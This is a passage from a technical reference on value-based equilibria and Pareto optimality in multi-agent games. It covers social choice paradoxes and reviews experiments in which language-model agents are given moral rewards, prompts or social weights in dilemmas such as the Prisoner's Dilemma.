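| Utility applied after averaging | Finite game, any other utility | Not always |
| Best-ethical equilibrium | Finite game, single ethical score, ethical optimum independent of others | Always |
| Best-ethical equilibrium | Ethical optimum depends on others | Not always |
| Simple Kantian equilibrium | Finite symmetric game, mixing allowed | Always |
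| Berge equilibrium | Finite game | Not always |

### Multiplicity and the cost of finding an equilibrium

An existence theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not identify which one the agents will reach. For example, two agents who value equality and may use any plan for ten rounds have at least the 1,024 equilibria counted earlier. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that, for learning agents, equilibria can also differ in quality. *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (2023) notes that computing a particular equilibrium is even harder than computing an arbitrary one. Its algorithm has every agent pursue the sum of all the agents' utilities. This makes the search easier because the maximum of a shared score is always an equilibrium, but the result no longer describes agents that hold different values.

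How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on the game. Linear programming, a fast and standard method, can solve two-player games of pure conflict, such as the one between equality and hierarchy. It can also find a correlated equilibrium of any finite game written out as a table. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game.

The ten-round example game is easy to solve despite its 2¹⁰²³ plans per agent. The scores for equality and gain depend only on the agents' current holdings and their next moves. After *t* rounds, (*t* + 1)² pairs of holdings are possible, so the agents can face at most 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385 situations. One can solve a two-by-two game for each situation, working backwards from the last round, and combine the solutions into an alignment equilibrium. The task grows quickly with more agents, since each additional agent with two actions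 doubles the number of joint moves in every round.

For large games, researchers usually accept an approximation such as the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this concept as a response to the difficulty of computing exact equilibria. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the policies their agents learn are more accurately described as ε-equilibria than as exact equilibria. This description is informative only if someone measures ε, because alignment scores lie between −1 and 1 and every set of strategies is therefore an ε-equilibrium when ε is 2.

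Sampling also limits precision. With 10,000 independent paths, the standard error of an alignment score can be as high as 0.01, so comparing sampled scores cannot reliably detect gains much smaller than that. It can detect larger gains, such as the one of about 0.07 that shows it is not an equilibrium for equality when every player cooperates with probability 0.1.

Agents that learn are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. An evolutionary dynamic is a rule by which a population gradually shifts towards more successful strategies, and Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) cite proofs that no reasonable dynamic of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in all games. In some games, the population cycles or behaves in more complicated ways, even though Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

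## What Pareto optimality means when values differ

Every finite set of outcomes contains a Pareto optimal one, whatever scores the agents give them, whereas an equilibrium may not exist. The difficulty is deciding which scores to compare. Ordinary payoffs give each agent one number for each outcome, but with several agents and several values, "Pareto optimality" can refer to three different relations.

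### Comparing agents, values or both

An outcome can be Pareto optimal in any of these ways:

- Across agents: each agent has one score, and no other outcome raises one agent's score without lowering another's. This is the Pareto optimal alignment of Montes and Sierra. The agents may share a value or hold different ones.
- Across values: a single agent has a score for each value, and no other outcome raises one of these scores without lowering another. A Pareto equilibrium applies this test to every agent, but only to the outcomes that the agent can reach alone.
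- Across agents and values: no other outcome raises any agent's score on any value without lowering some other score, whoever it belongs to.

The table shows the results of these tests for the four outcomes of one round of the example game, using the same scores for gain and equality as before.

| Scores compared | Pareto optimal outcomes |
|---|---|
| Both agents, equality only | Both cooperate; both defect |
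| Both agents, gain only | Both cooperate; A defects alone; B defects alone |
| A's gain and equality | Both cooperate; A defects alone |
| B's gain and equality | Both cooperate; B defects alone |
| Both agents, gain and equality | Both cooperate; A defects alone; B defects alone |

Mutual defection is Pareto optimal only when equality is the sole value. It ties with mutual cooperation on equality, but mutual cooperation scores higher on gain. Adding a score can remove an outcome from the Pareto optimal set only by breaking a tie in this way. Otherwise, the set stays the same or grows.

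If A values both its own gain and equality, the Pareto-optimal outcomes for those two values are the same as they would be if A cared only about gain and B only about equality, because the equality score is the same for both agents. But the two conflicts need different solutions. An agent that holds both values may decide for itself how much gain to give up for equality, whereas making A give up gain for B's value requires a justification that A could be asked to accept.

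When all agents give each outcome the same score, the Pareto optimal outcomes are those with the highest score. This is why Montes and Sierra's equilibria for equality include Pareto optimal outcomes. The same would hold for less attractive values. If both agents valued hierarchy, an outcome where only one of them defects would be both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal.

The wording of the definition also matters when agents have incomplete preferences. Pareto principles often speak of changes that leave no one worse off. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that this is more permissive than requiring the change to be at least as good for everyone, because an agent that cannot compare two positions finds neither of them worse. Consider four options, with each agent's scores for gain and safety:

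| Option | A's gain, safety | B's gain, safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |

Each step down the table, and the step from option 4 back to option 1, improves one agent's position and moves the other agent to a position that it cannot compare with its old one. If a change counted as better whenever one agent gained and the other's position was "not worse", each option would be better than the one before it, option 1 would be better than option 4, and none would be Pareto optimal. Hedden rejects that version of the principle because it leads to such cycles. The test across agents and values avoids them, and all four options pass it.

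### Levelling down

A designer who considers only equality has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, although cooperation gives each agent 6 instead of 3. The designer may even prefer a result with lower payoffs. If A defects alone in one round and both agents cooperate in the next, A ends up with 15 and B with 6. If both defect in both rounds, each ends up with 6. The second result gives both agents higher equality scores, although A receives 9 less and B receives no more. Moral philosophers call this levelling down, and some consider it a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

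If equality, measured by the Gini index, is the only value, then (3, 3) is Pareto optimal because no outcome is more equal. But a Pareto improvement in payoffs is attractive because it benefits someone and harms nobody, whereas a Pareto improvement in equality scores may lower someone's payoff without raising anyone's. Pareto optimality therefore has its usual appeal only if the scores measure how well off the agents are.

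Any pure measure of inequality, including the Gini index, treats (3, 3) and (6, 6) alike. The designer could instead score an outcome by the wealth of the poorer agent, which gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for lone defection. Another option is to multiply average wealth by 1 − GI, which gives 6, 3 and 2.25. Either formula makes mutual cooperation the only optimum. For the two-round results, the first formula gives 6 to both (15, 6) and (6, 6), but the second gives 8.25 to (15, 6) and 6 to (6, 6). Both formulas reward wealth as well as equality, and choosing between them means deciding how much inequality to accept in return for more wealth.

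The main fault is therefore using a single value. Once the designer also scores gain, mutual cooperation dominates mutual defection. The choice between (15, 6) and (6, 6) is harder. A gains more under (15, 6), but (6, 6) is more equal, so neither dominates the other. Someone who thinks levelling down has nothing in its favour must reject the equality score in such cases, because (6, 6) will remain undominated however many other scores are added.

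### How many options survive

If scores on different values are kept separate, most options soon become undominated as values are added. Suppose a designer compares 100 options whose scores on different values are independent and never tie. With one value, exactly one option is undominated.

With two values, rank the options from best to worst on the first. The option in place *k* is undominated if it has the highest second score among the top *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

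1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

With three values, the option in place *k* has to be undominated on the other two values among the top *k*. By the previous result, the expected number of options among those *k* that are undominated on two values is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, so the probability for the option in place *k* is this sum divided by *k*. Adding up these probabilities gives about 14.3 expected undominated options. The same method gives 27.9 for four values and 43.9 for five.

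In a comparison across agents and values, the number of scores can also grow with the number of agents. If ten agents each have their own scores on two values, each option has 20 scores. The chance that a given option beats another on all 20 is less than one in a million, so the expected number of dominated options among the 100 is below 0.01.

*On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* proves that the expected number of undominated options among *n* grows no faster than a multiple of (log *n*)^(*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of scores. The undominated share therefore shrinks as *n* grows, but with many scores, *n* must be enormous before the share is small.

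Real values are rarely independent. If two values tend to rise together, fewer options are Pareto optimal than these figures suggest, and if they conflict, more are. For example, equality and hierarchy are exact opposites, so no option can dominate another on both.

### What depends on the scale

Whether one outcome dominates another depends only on how the outcomes rank on each score, so replacing the scores with any others that preserve these rankings doesn't change which pure outcomes are Pareto optimal. The pure equilibria also stay the same when each agent has a single score, because a pure strategy is a best reply if no other pure strategy leads to a higher-ranked outcome.

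Mixed equilibria also depend on the distances between the scores. Two agents that each subtract half the wealth gap from their own wealth, like those described earlier, have a mixed equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 5/6. Replacing their scores with ranks, from 3 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst, keeps both pure equilibria but lowers that probability to 1/2. If the comparison includes mixed strategies, whether an outcome is Pareto optimal can also depend on these distances, as it did for mutual cooperation when the lone defector's payoff rose from 9 to 15.

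Alignment scores are averages over time, so the scale of the grounding function can matter even for pure strategies. Compare two histories of three rounds:

| History | Equality after each round | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A defects alone, B defects alone, both cooperate | −1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Both cooperate, A defects alone, A defects alone | 1, 0.14, −0.2 | 0.31 |

Raising the 0.14 score to 0.24 and the −0.2 score to −0.1 keeps the states in the same order but lifts the second average to 0.38, which reverses the designer's preference between the two histories.

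Merging values into one score requires more than knowing how each value ranks the outcomes. Suppose A adds its scores for gain and equality. Mutual cooperation gets 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 and defecting alone gets 1 − 1 = 0, so A prefers mutual cooperation. If gain ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the totals would be 13/3 and 9, and A would rather defect. Addition therefore requires comparable units, although adding a constant to every gain score would not change A's preference. Multiplication requires a meaningful zero. The pair (1, 0.2) has a smaller product than (0.5, 0.5), and doubling both second scores does not change that, but adding 1 to them reverses the order, giving products of 1.2 and 0.75. Fitting every value to a scale from −1 to +1 gives them a common numerical unit and zero, but it does not show that one unit of equality matters as much as one unit of gain.

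### Sen's liberal paradox

Some philosophers doubt that an option is better even when every agent prefers it, the case where Pareto dominance seems hardest to dispute. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) shows that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with individual liberty.

Sen's example concerns a prude, a lewd and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd read it. The lewd would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each may decide whether he reads the book, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both would rather the prude read it than the lewd, so each of the three options is worse than one of the others.

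Sen proves that no rule can rank social options without cycles and also meet three conditions: it works for all possible preferences, it follows unanimous preferences, and it lets at least two people each settle the ranking of at least one pair of options. The example game has the same structure. If A may choose its own action, A defecting alone ranks above mutual cooperation. If B may choose too, mutual defection ranks above A defecting alone. But both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so following their unanimous preference completes a cycle.

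The paradox matters here because many values, such as piety or decency, apply to other people's conduct. If the prude's score depends on what the lewd person reads, an outcome can be Pareto optimal across agents only because the prude's disapproval counts.

Hillinger and Lapham held that liberalism requires no more than the Pareto principle when people's choices affect one another, and Sen (1971) replied to them in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Their view is plausible for the example game, where defection reduces the other agent's wealth, but less so for the book, where the lewd's reading affects the prude only because the prude minds. If minding counts as being affected, people could lose any freedom to someone who objected strongly enough.

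Other replies give up one of Sen's conditions. One excludes the preferences that cause the conflict, but *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* doubts that this is easy to do. A reply in the spirit of John Stuart Mill keeps the Pareto principle for choosing a code of rights and for the choices people make within it. Another reply treats a right as control over one's own action instead of a say in the social ranking. The contradiction then becomes the familiar problem of an equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal, which the two readers could try to solve by agreement. The website Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict remains even when people can describe the options in their own terms.

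### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to relying on agreement when people have opposite reasons for it. Suppose A values equality, B values hierarchy, and a proposed tax will either equalise their holdings or leave one of them with everything. Without the tax, the other outcome will occur. A thinks the tax has an 80% chance of producing equality, and B thinks it has an 80% chance of producing inequality. Both expect a score of 0.6 with the tax and −0.6 without it, so the tax is a Pareto improvement in expected alignment. But either way, their scores will add up to 0, and one of them will get the worst possible result.

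Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want it because they hope it will end their country's traditional way of life. The rest expect that way of life to survive and want only the convenience. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge, that a bare preference is not a reason, and that the Pareto principle allows the observer no reasons beyond those of the citizens. The citizens' reasons conflict, so their unanimous preference gives the observer no reason to prefer the bridge. Such cases are common. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people with different beliefs and opposite preferences over some pair of results will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many choices.

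The problem can arise without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the tradition and make life easier for the poor. Cynics score these effects +2 and −1, and sentimentalists score them −1 and +2. Each group's total is +1, so both support the bridge. Under the comparison across agents and values, the bridge is not an improvement, because each group scores one effect negatively. Keeping the scores separate exposes the disagreement here, but not in the tax case, where each agent has only one value.

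A defender of the Pareto principle can reply that both groups know the facts and get what they want on balance. Mongin's view partly allows for this reply, because he distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. A unanimous vote may make a decision legitimate without showing that its result is better.

Another reply limits the principle to cases in which people agree on both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. Mongin considers this restriction and finds that even shared beliefs can mislead. For example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who draws a white ball will think so because the other ball is probably black, while someone who draws a black ball will expect a total of zero,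 which is even. An observer who hears both statements can therefore infer that both balls were white and that the total is even, contrary to what both people believe.

"Ex post" welfare economists apply the Pareto principle only to final results and leave the observer to judge the probabilities. This resolves the tax example, because no final result is better for both A and B. Mongin objects that it does not resolve the example of the cynics and sentimentalists, who disagree about results that are certain.

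Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, rejects the principle more generally as "an ill-begotten hybrid" of individual preferences and general good. He thinks a principle should connect preferences with what ought to come about, or each person's good with the general good. An alignment score may measure neither an agent's preferences nor its good, so even if every agent's score rises, we need a further argument to conclude that the outcome ought to come about or that it increases the general good.

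### Pairwise preferences as a game

Another approach does without scores and asks only how many people prefer one option to another. Suppose three equally large groups rank the options X, Y and Z as follows:

- Group 1: X, Y, Z
- Group 2: Y, Z, X
- Group 3: Z, X, Y

With three equal groups, two-thirds of the population can prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that it occurs whenever each group makes up less than half of the population. Every option is some group's favourite, so all three are Pareto optimal and Pareto dominance cannot be used to choose among them.

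Suppose two players each choose an option, and each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer their option to the other player's, or 1/2 if both choose the same one. If one player always chooses X, the other can get 2/3 by choosing Z, and a player who always chooses Y or always chooses Z can be beaten in the same way. In equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3. Against X, for example, a player using this mixture gets 1/2 with X, 1/3 with Y and 2/3 with Z, which averages 1/2. Neither player can do better against this mixture by switching to a single option or a different mixture.

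*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) calls such an equilibrium strategy a maximal lottery and credits the idea to Kreweras (1965) and the first thorough study to Fishburn (1984). One always exists when there are finitely many options, and *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) notes that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of options. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. The lottery also never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, because moving its probability to the better option would produce a lottery that beats the original.

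The players in this game represent rival proposals, not members of the group. The equilibrium is stable in that no rival proposal would win a majority against it on average. The method can also be applied to one agent's values by treating each value as a voter. This requires only a ranking of the options under each value, so the choice of scale does not matter, but someone still has to decide how many votes each value gets.

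*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this game to large language models. A policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and two policies compete to produce the responses that human raters prefer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes the resulting alignment as finding a policy that no other policy dominates, instead of one that maximises an unobserved utility function. Here, one policy dominates another if it wins more than half of their comparisons, even if it isn't better for everyone. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that without this penalty the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, so it wins at least half of the time against any other policy.

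*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues that the equal mixture respects the diversity of the raters, while any fixed choice would arbitrarily favour one group. It adds that combining two groups of users that separately lead to the same lottery leaves that lottery unchanged, and that duplicating an option does not affect the chances of unrelated options.

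The argument from diversity works best for groups of equal size. If groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the equilibrium picks X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.2 and Z with 0.3. The smallest group's favourite is then more likely to be picked than the second-largest group's. Even with equal groups, two-thirds of the people would have preferred the same alternative to whichever option the lottery picks.

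When there is a majority, the equilibrium may ignore everyone else. If 51% prefer X and 49% prefer Y, it always picks X. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that this is a drawback for a model that offers a user several responses, because additional copies of X don't help those who want Y. For *k* responses, the paper proposes a game with *k* + 1 players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and no player can do better by changing its policy. If a model offers *k* responses from this policy, the user therefore finds one of them at least as good as a single response from any other policy with probability at least *k*/(*k* + 1), or 90% for nine responses. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general. The benefit depends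 on users being able to pick different responses, so it does not extend to a decision such as a tax, where the same choice applies to everyone.

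## Whether agents would stay at an equilibrium over values

A set of strategies can be both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal for equality even though the agents have no reason to keep to it. Mutual cooperation in one round of the example game is such a set. If A wants wealth, it defects, and the equality score falls from 1 to −1. B then does better by defecting too, and the score returns to 1. A designer who watched only that score would miss that each agent now gets half as much as under mutual cooperation.

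The value in this example is a score that an evaluator gives to what the agents do. A value can also be a motive that changes what an agent chooses, but Montes and Sierra's definition requires only a score. An equilibrium over scores predicts behaviour if the agents act on those scores, or if their actual motives happen to lead them to the same strategies. The second condition holds for mutual defection, which is an equilibrium both for equality and for payoffs, so agents that want only wealth will stay there.

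Good conduct alone does not reveal an agent's motive, because different motives can lead to the same choice. Seeing how the agent responds when it knows what its partner will do helps distinguish between them.

| What the agent wants | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Its own wealth | Defects | Defects |
| Equal holdings | Cooperates | Defects |
| Both agents' wealth, weighted equally | Cooperates | Cooperates |

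An agent that returns kindness, as in Rabin's theory, can behave like the agent in the middle row, but not towards a partner that can only cooperate.

### Equality-seekers among payoff-seekers

Even agents that do want equality may stop cooperating if too many others want wealth. The following calculation is this reference's own.

In a large population, agents meet in random pairs for one round of the example game. A share *s* of them want equal holdings within their pair, the rest are payoff-seekers who want wealth, and nobody can tell which kind of partner they have. Payoff-seekers always defect. If each equality-seeker cooperates with probability *m*, a random partner cooperates with probability *sm*. As with two agents, an equality-seeker then does best to cooperate if *sm* is above 1/2 and to defect if it is below 1/2. Cooperation by all equality-seekers (*m* = 1) is therefore stable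 only if *s* is at least 1/2. If *s* is smaller, an equality-seeker is more likely to meet a defector than a cooperator, so defecting gives it a better chance of equal holdings. Universal defection is stable even if everyone wants equality, because an agent with a partner who is sure to defect can get equal holdings only by defecting too.

A large enough share of equality-seekers does not guarantee cooperation either. If 80% of the population want equality, an equality-seeker prefers to cooperate only when more than 62.5% of the equality-seekers do so, which is more than half of the population (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If fewer cooperate at the start, the population moves towards universal defection.

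The cooperative equilibrium is also less equal than universal defection if there are any payoff-seekers. When 80% of agents are equality-seekers and all of them cooperate, an equality-seeker's expected score is 0.6, compared with 1 when everybody defects. No equality-seeker can reach the better score alone. Cooperating equality-seekers have an average wealth of 6*s* and payoff-seekers 3 + 6*s*, so the payoff-seekers are always 3 ahead. If agents copy whoever is doing better, the share of equality-seekers shrinks until it reaches 1/2, and then cooperation breaks down. Alger and Weibull likewise argue that evolution favours self-interest under random matching.

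An agent that cares about gain as well needs more like-minded company. If it puts weight *w* on equality and 1 − *w* on gain, using Montes and Sierra's scores, it cooperates with the others of its kind only when

*s* ≥ 1/2 + (1 − *w*)/(6*w*).

With equal weights, the share must be at least 2/3. With a weight of 1/4 on equality, fewer than one agent in a hundred can be a payoff-seeker. Agents that give both partners' wealth equal weight cooperate even with defectors, so they need no minimum share.

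The threshold depends on agents being matched without knowing each other's values. If equality-seekers could recognise each other, they would cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, which would make holdings equal in every pair.

### Agents trained on a moral reward

The most direct way to turn a value into a motive is to train an agent on it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi first did this with simple reinforcement learners. In 2023, they paired learners in repeated dilemmas and gave each a moral reward, such as one for equality between the two payoffs. In 2024, they put learners with different moral rewards into one population and let them choose their partners.

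Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, carried the method over to a language model, a program trained to predict text. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In different runs, the model learned from one of four rewards:

- its own payoff (selfish)
- the sum of both players' payoffs (utilitarian)
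- a penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated (deontological)
- its own payoff combined with that penalty

The model's partner either played tit-for-tat or was another learning model. The moral rewards changed the model's behavior, and a model that had first learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other small games.

The agents here did choose according to the value they were trained on, at least within these games. But the rewards differ in which behavior they would make stable. The utilitarian reward is the payoff of an altruist who weights both agents' wealth equally, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for two such agents in a single round of the example game. Under the deontological penalty, two agents that always cooperate and two that always defect are both in equilibrium, because neither pair ever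 incurs the penalty. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects incurs it only once, in the second round, because its partner never cooperates again.

Training against a fixed partner resembles one half of Nash's test, because the learner looks for a reply that earns more of its own reward while the partner's strategy stays the same. It doesn't test whether the partner would want to change, since the experimenters imposed tit-for-tat. When both partners learn, each searches for improvements, but training can end before it finds them. Neither design includes a separate check for better replies after training, so the results show that agents learned moral conduct but don't establish that they reached an equilibrium.

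Fine-tuning on worked examples raises a further problem, because the examples contain assumptions about how other people behave. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one trained to be purely self-interested and the other to follow Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*. The training examples were the choices that maximise each type's utility in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player moves first. Both types received the same fixed beliefs about how others play (0.33, 0.28 and 0.11), so the examples taught best replies to those beliefs. In an equilibrium, the beliefs would also have to match what the partners do, and two *homo moralis* agents playing each other might cooperate more or less often than the fixed beliefs imply.

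*MoralReason* (2025) trained models without partner agents. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, a model trained on utilitarian reasoning reached an alignment score of 0.964, an improvement of 0.757, and one trained on deontological reasoning reached 0.657, an improvement of 0.450. These results show that training can shift a model's moral choices, but because each dilemma is a single decision, they don't show whether the model would keep making those choices when another agent exploits them.

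An evaluator's score can also serve as the reward. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had a language model negotiate with a frozen copy of itself over 1,100 invented dilemmas. The two sides had opposing personas, such as one that minimises costs and one that maximises quality. A second model scored the agreed solution from 0 to 5 on "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the two sides failed to agree within seven turns, the reward was zero. The trained model resolved conflicts considerably better than both the original and a version trained without negotiation.

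Freezing one copy at each step does not test whether either side would stay with the agreement. The reward measures the quality of the joint solution, and both sides receive a prompt to consider each other's objectives. A negotiator that pursued only its own persona's objectives might gain by holding out, but the training does not reward it for trying.

### Moral wording set against payoffs

Many agents will not be trained on a particular value and will only be given a description of a situation in which one choice is plainly more ethical. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a description is enough to make language models choose the more ethical option. Their simulation, MoralSim, put nine models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated two-player public goods game. Each game had a neutral version and three moral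 versions, which were about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy and making a product without harming the environment. In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if only one company trains its model on privacy-violating data, it wins 75% of the new users.

The models had no instructions to pursue a goal. Their opponents always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the set-ups the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. Backmann and colleagues ran each of the 32 set-ups five times. The table gives some of the averages, in percent.

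| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Relative payoff, moral versions | Match with opponent's last move, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 24.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 32.3 | 57.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 83.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 91.5 | 55.6 |

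Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, but none did so consistently. The threat of early termination lowered cooperation in all of them. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models would do.

The relative payoff is close to a test of whether the model could gain by deviating unilaterally. It compares the model's payoff in each round with the best and worst payoffs available given the opponent's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting scores 100% and cooperating scores 0%. Because these opponents never react, the best reply in each round is also the best reply over the whole run. So Qwen-3 played an exact best reply on payoffs in the neutral version. GPT-4o-mini was far from one in the moral versions, so any stable reason it had to cooperate was something other than payoff.

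The last column may help explain why. An agent that always cooperates or always defects matches half of these opponents, while one that seeks equality or reciprocates matches nearly all of them. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, at 76.1%, comes closest to that second pattern. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation looks largely unconditional, which would make it easy to exploit. Backmann and colleagues, drawing on Tennant and colleagues, also note this risk for moral agents.

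In a smaller set of experiments, four of the models played each other in the environmental version. GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet cooperated relatively often, more so in the public goods game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To show that this pattern was an equilibrium, Backmann and colleagues would have had to specify what each model values and check that no other strategy served those values better against the same partner.

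### Values set by prompt in a community

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, gave agents explicit values and studied a whole community. Twenty-five copies of GPT-4o had to consume about one unit of resources a day or drop out. Each day they could work at one of three factories, which split their output evenly among their workers. They could also explore, raise new residents, give gifts, attack each other and send messages. Zhang and colleagues strengthened or removed one of Schwartz's ten basic values at a time, using only the prompt, and checked the effect with value questionnaires.

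Removing benevolence or security from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept it low. Removing tradition caused a brief boom before the population settled. Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of agents given each treatment in steps of 25 percentage points. The outcome changed abruptly when about a quarter of agents had benevolence removed, or when about three quarters had power emphasised.

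These tipping points resemble the threshold for equality-seekers in the example game, but that threshold is the share at which an equality-seeker's best reply switches. A tipping point in the community is the share at which the average population changes sharply, and nobody calculated best replies on either side of it.

Zhang and colleagues also use "equilibrium" in another sense, for a population size at which they estimated no expected change from one day to the next. One such equilibrium is a high population to which the community returns after small losses, and the other is a tipping point below which it tends to dwindle. The distance between them was 19.0 residents in the untreated community and 5.4 without benevolence, so a community without benevolence could survive only much smaller losses. A population can hold steady even if no resident is content with its strategy, since residents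 might rob each other every day while births make up for the deaths.

The prompted values influenced choices. For example, emphasising power correlated with more betrayal, at 0.87. But no experiment tested whether one resident could serve its value better by changing its strategy while the other 24 kept theirs. The study shows how behaviour and survival vary with the mix of values, and Zhang and colleagues call their stability analysis empirical. They also warn that prompts produce temporary tendencies, that scarce resources make cooperation unusually important, and that the language model used to classify behaviour may share the agents' biases.

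Zhang and colleagues measured how equal the residents' holdings were with a score of 1 minus the Gini index, averaged over time. Emphasising tradition raised the score from 0.5 to 0.7, although the community's prompts did not tell anyone to pursue equality. An observer who inferred the agents' values from the score would therefore have picked the wrong value.

### A social weight in the selection rule

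A designer who can train neither the model nor its partners may still control how an agent picks among its options. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, have each agent maximise

(1 − λ) × its own reward + λ × the average reward of the group,

where λ, the social weight, lies between 0 and 1. They state that this introduces no new equilibrium concept, only a new game with different utilities, which agrees with the view that payoffs can already include values. In the example game, cooperating costs an agent 3 and raises the average by 1.5, so it becomes a best reply when λ is at least 2/3.

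Their own model is a shared resource with capacity *C*, such as a limit on how many requests a group of programs may send. Each of *n* agents chooses a demand, and *X* is the total. An agent's reward is its demand minus an equal share of the damage from overload:

reward = demand − (β/*n*) × (*X* − *C*) when *X* exceeds *C*,

where β, which is greater than 1, measures how severe the damage is. Once the system is overloaded, one more unit of demand brings the agent 1 − β/*n* and changes the average reward by (1 − β)/*n*. With five agents and β = 1.6, these come to 0.68 and −0.12. A selfish agent keeps asking for more. A socially weighted agent stops when

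0.68(1 − λ) − 0.12λ ≤ 0, that is, λ ≥ 0.85.

The general threshold is (*n* − β)/(*n* − 1). It falls to 0.5 when β is 3, because more severe damage gives even a selfish agent a stronger reason to hold back.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested this with five small language models, a capacity of 20, and episodes of 20 steps, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In all five models, sustained stability appeared only at high values of λ, and the sharpest improvements came near 0.85. When they repeated the test on one of the models with β = 3, overload disappeared once λ reached 0.5.

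The social weight governed the choices from outside the language models. Each model proposed possible demands, a formula scored each proposal for private benefit and group welfare, and the rule selected the one with the highest weighted total. The experiment shows that the rule can steer agents built on different models, but it gives no evidence that the models themselves care about the group.

The formula also differs from the theory. It scores private benefit by the size of the demand, leaving out the agent's share of the damage, and divides private benefit and welfare by separate constants. By this report's calculation, no fixed choice of those constants puts the threshold at both 0.85 and 0.5. Constants that give 0.5 for the severe case give about 0.77 for the milder one, rather than 0.85. Mumcu and Yilmaz allow for further terms in the group score, which could shift these numbers, but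 the match with theory is still weaker evidence than it appears.

They did not test what happens when one agent abandons the social weight, but their model can be used to predict it. Suppose five agents demand 4 each, which uses the capacity exactly, and one of them becomes selfish and raises its demand to 10. If the others keep demanding 4, its reward rises from 4 to 8.08 and theirs fall to 2.08 each. If they then maximize their own weighted utility, they cut their demands until the overload ends, for example to 2.5 each. The selfish agent then receives 10, so the others' optimal response makes its deviation more profitable.

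In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive Nash equilibria for a population of language models. Each agent's action is the mixture of human groups it aligns with, and standard assumptions about utility lead to explicit formulas for the equilibria. Applied to social media, the model shows that every agent may ignore the same political groups. The agents choose whom to align with as a means to some other utility, so these are not alignment equilibria.

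### A direct test

Samoylenko observes in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* that research on language-model agents has mostly looked for behaviour close to Nash equilibrium on payoffs. The same methods could test an alignment equilibrium if the experimenter separated the value from the payoff. Such a test could use equality as the value and run for ten rounds of the example game.

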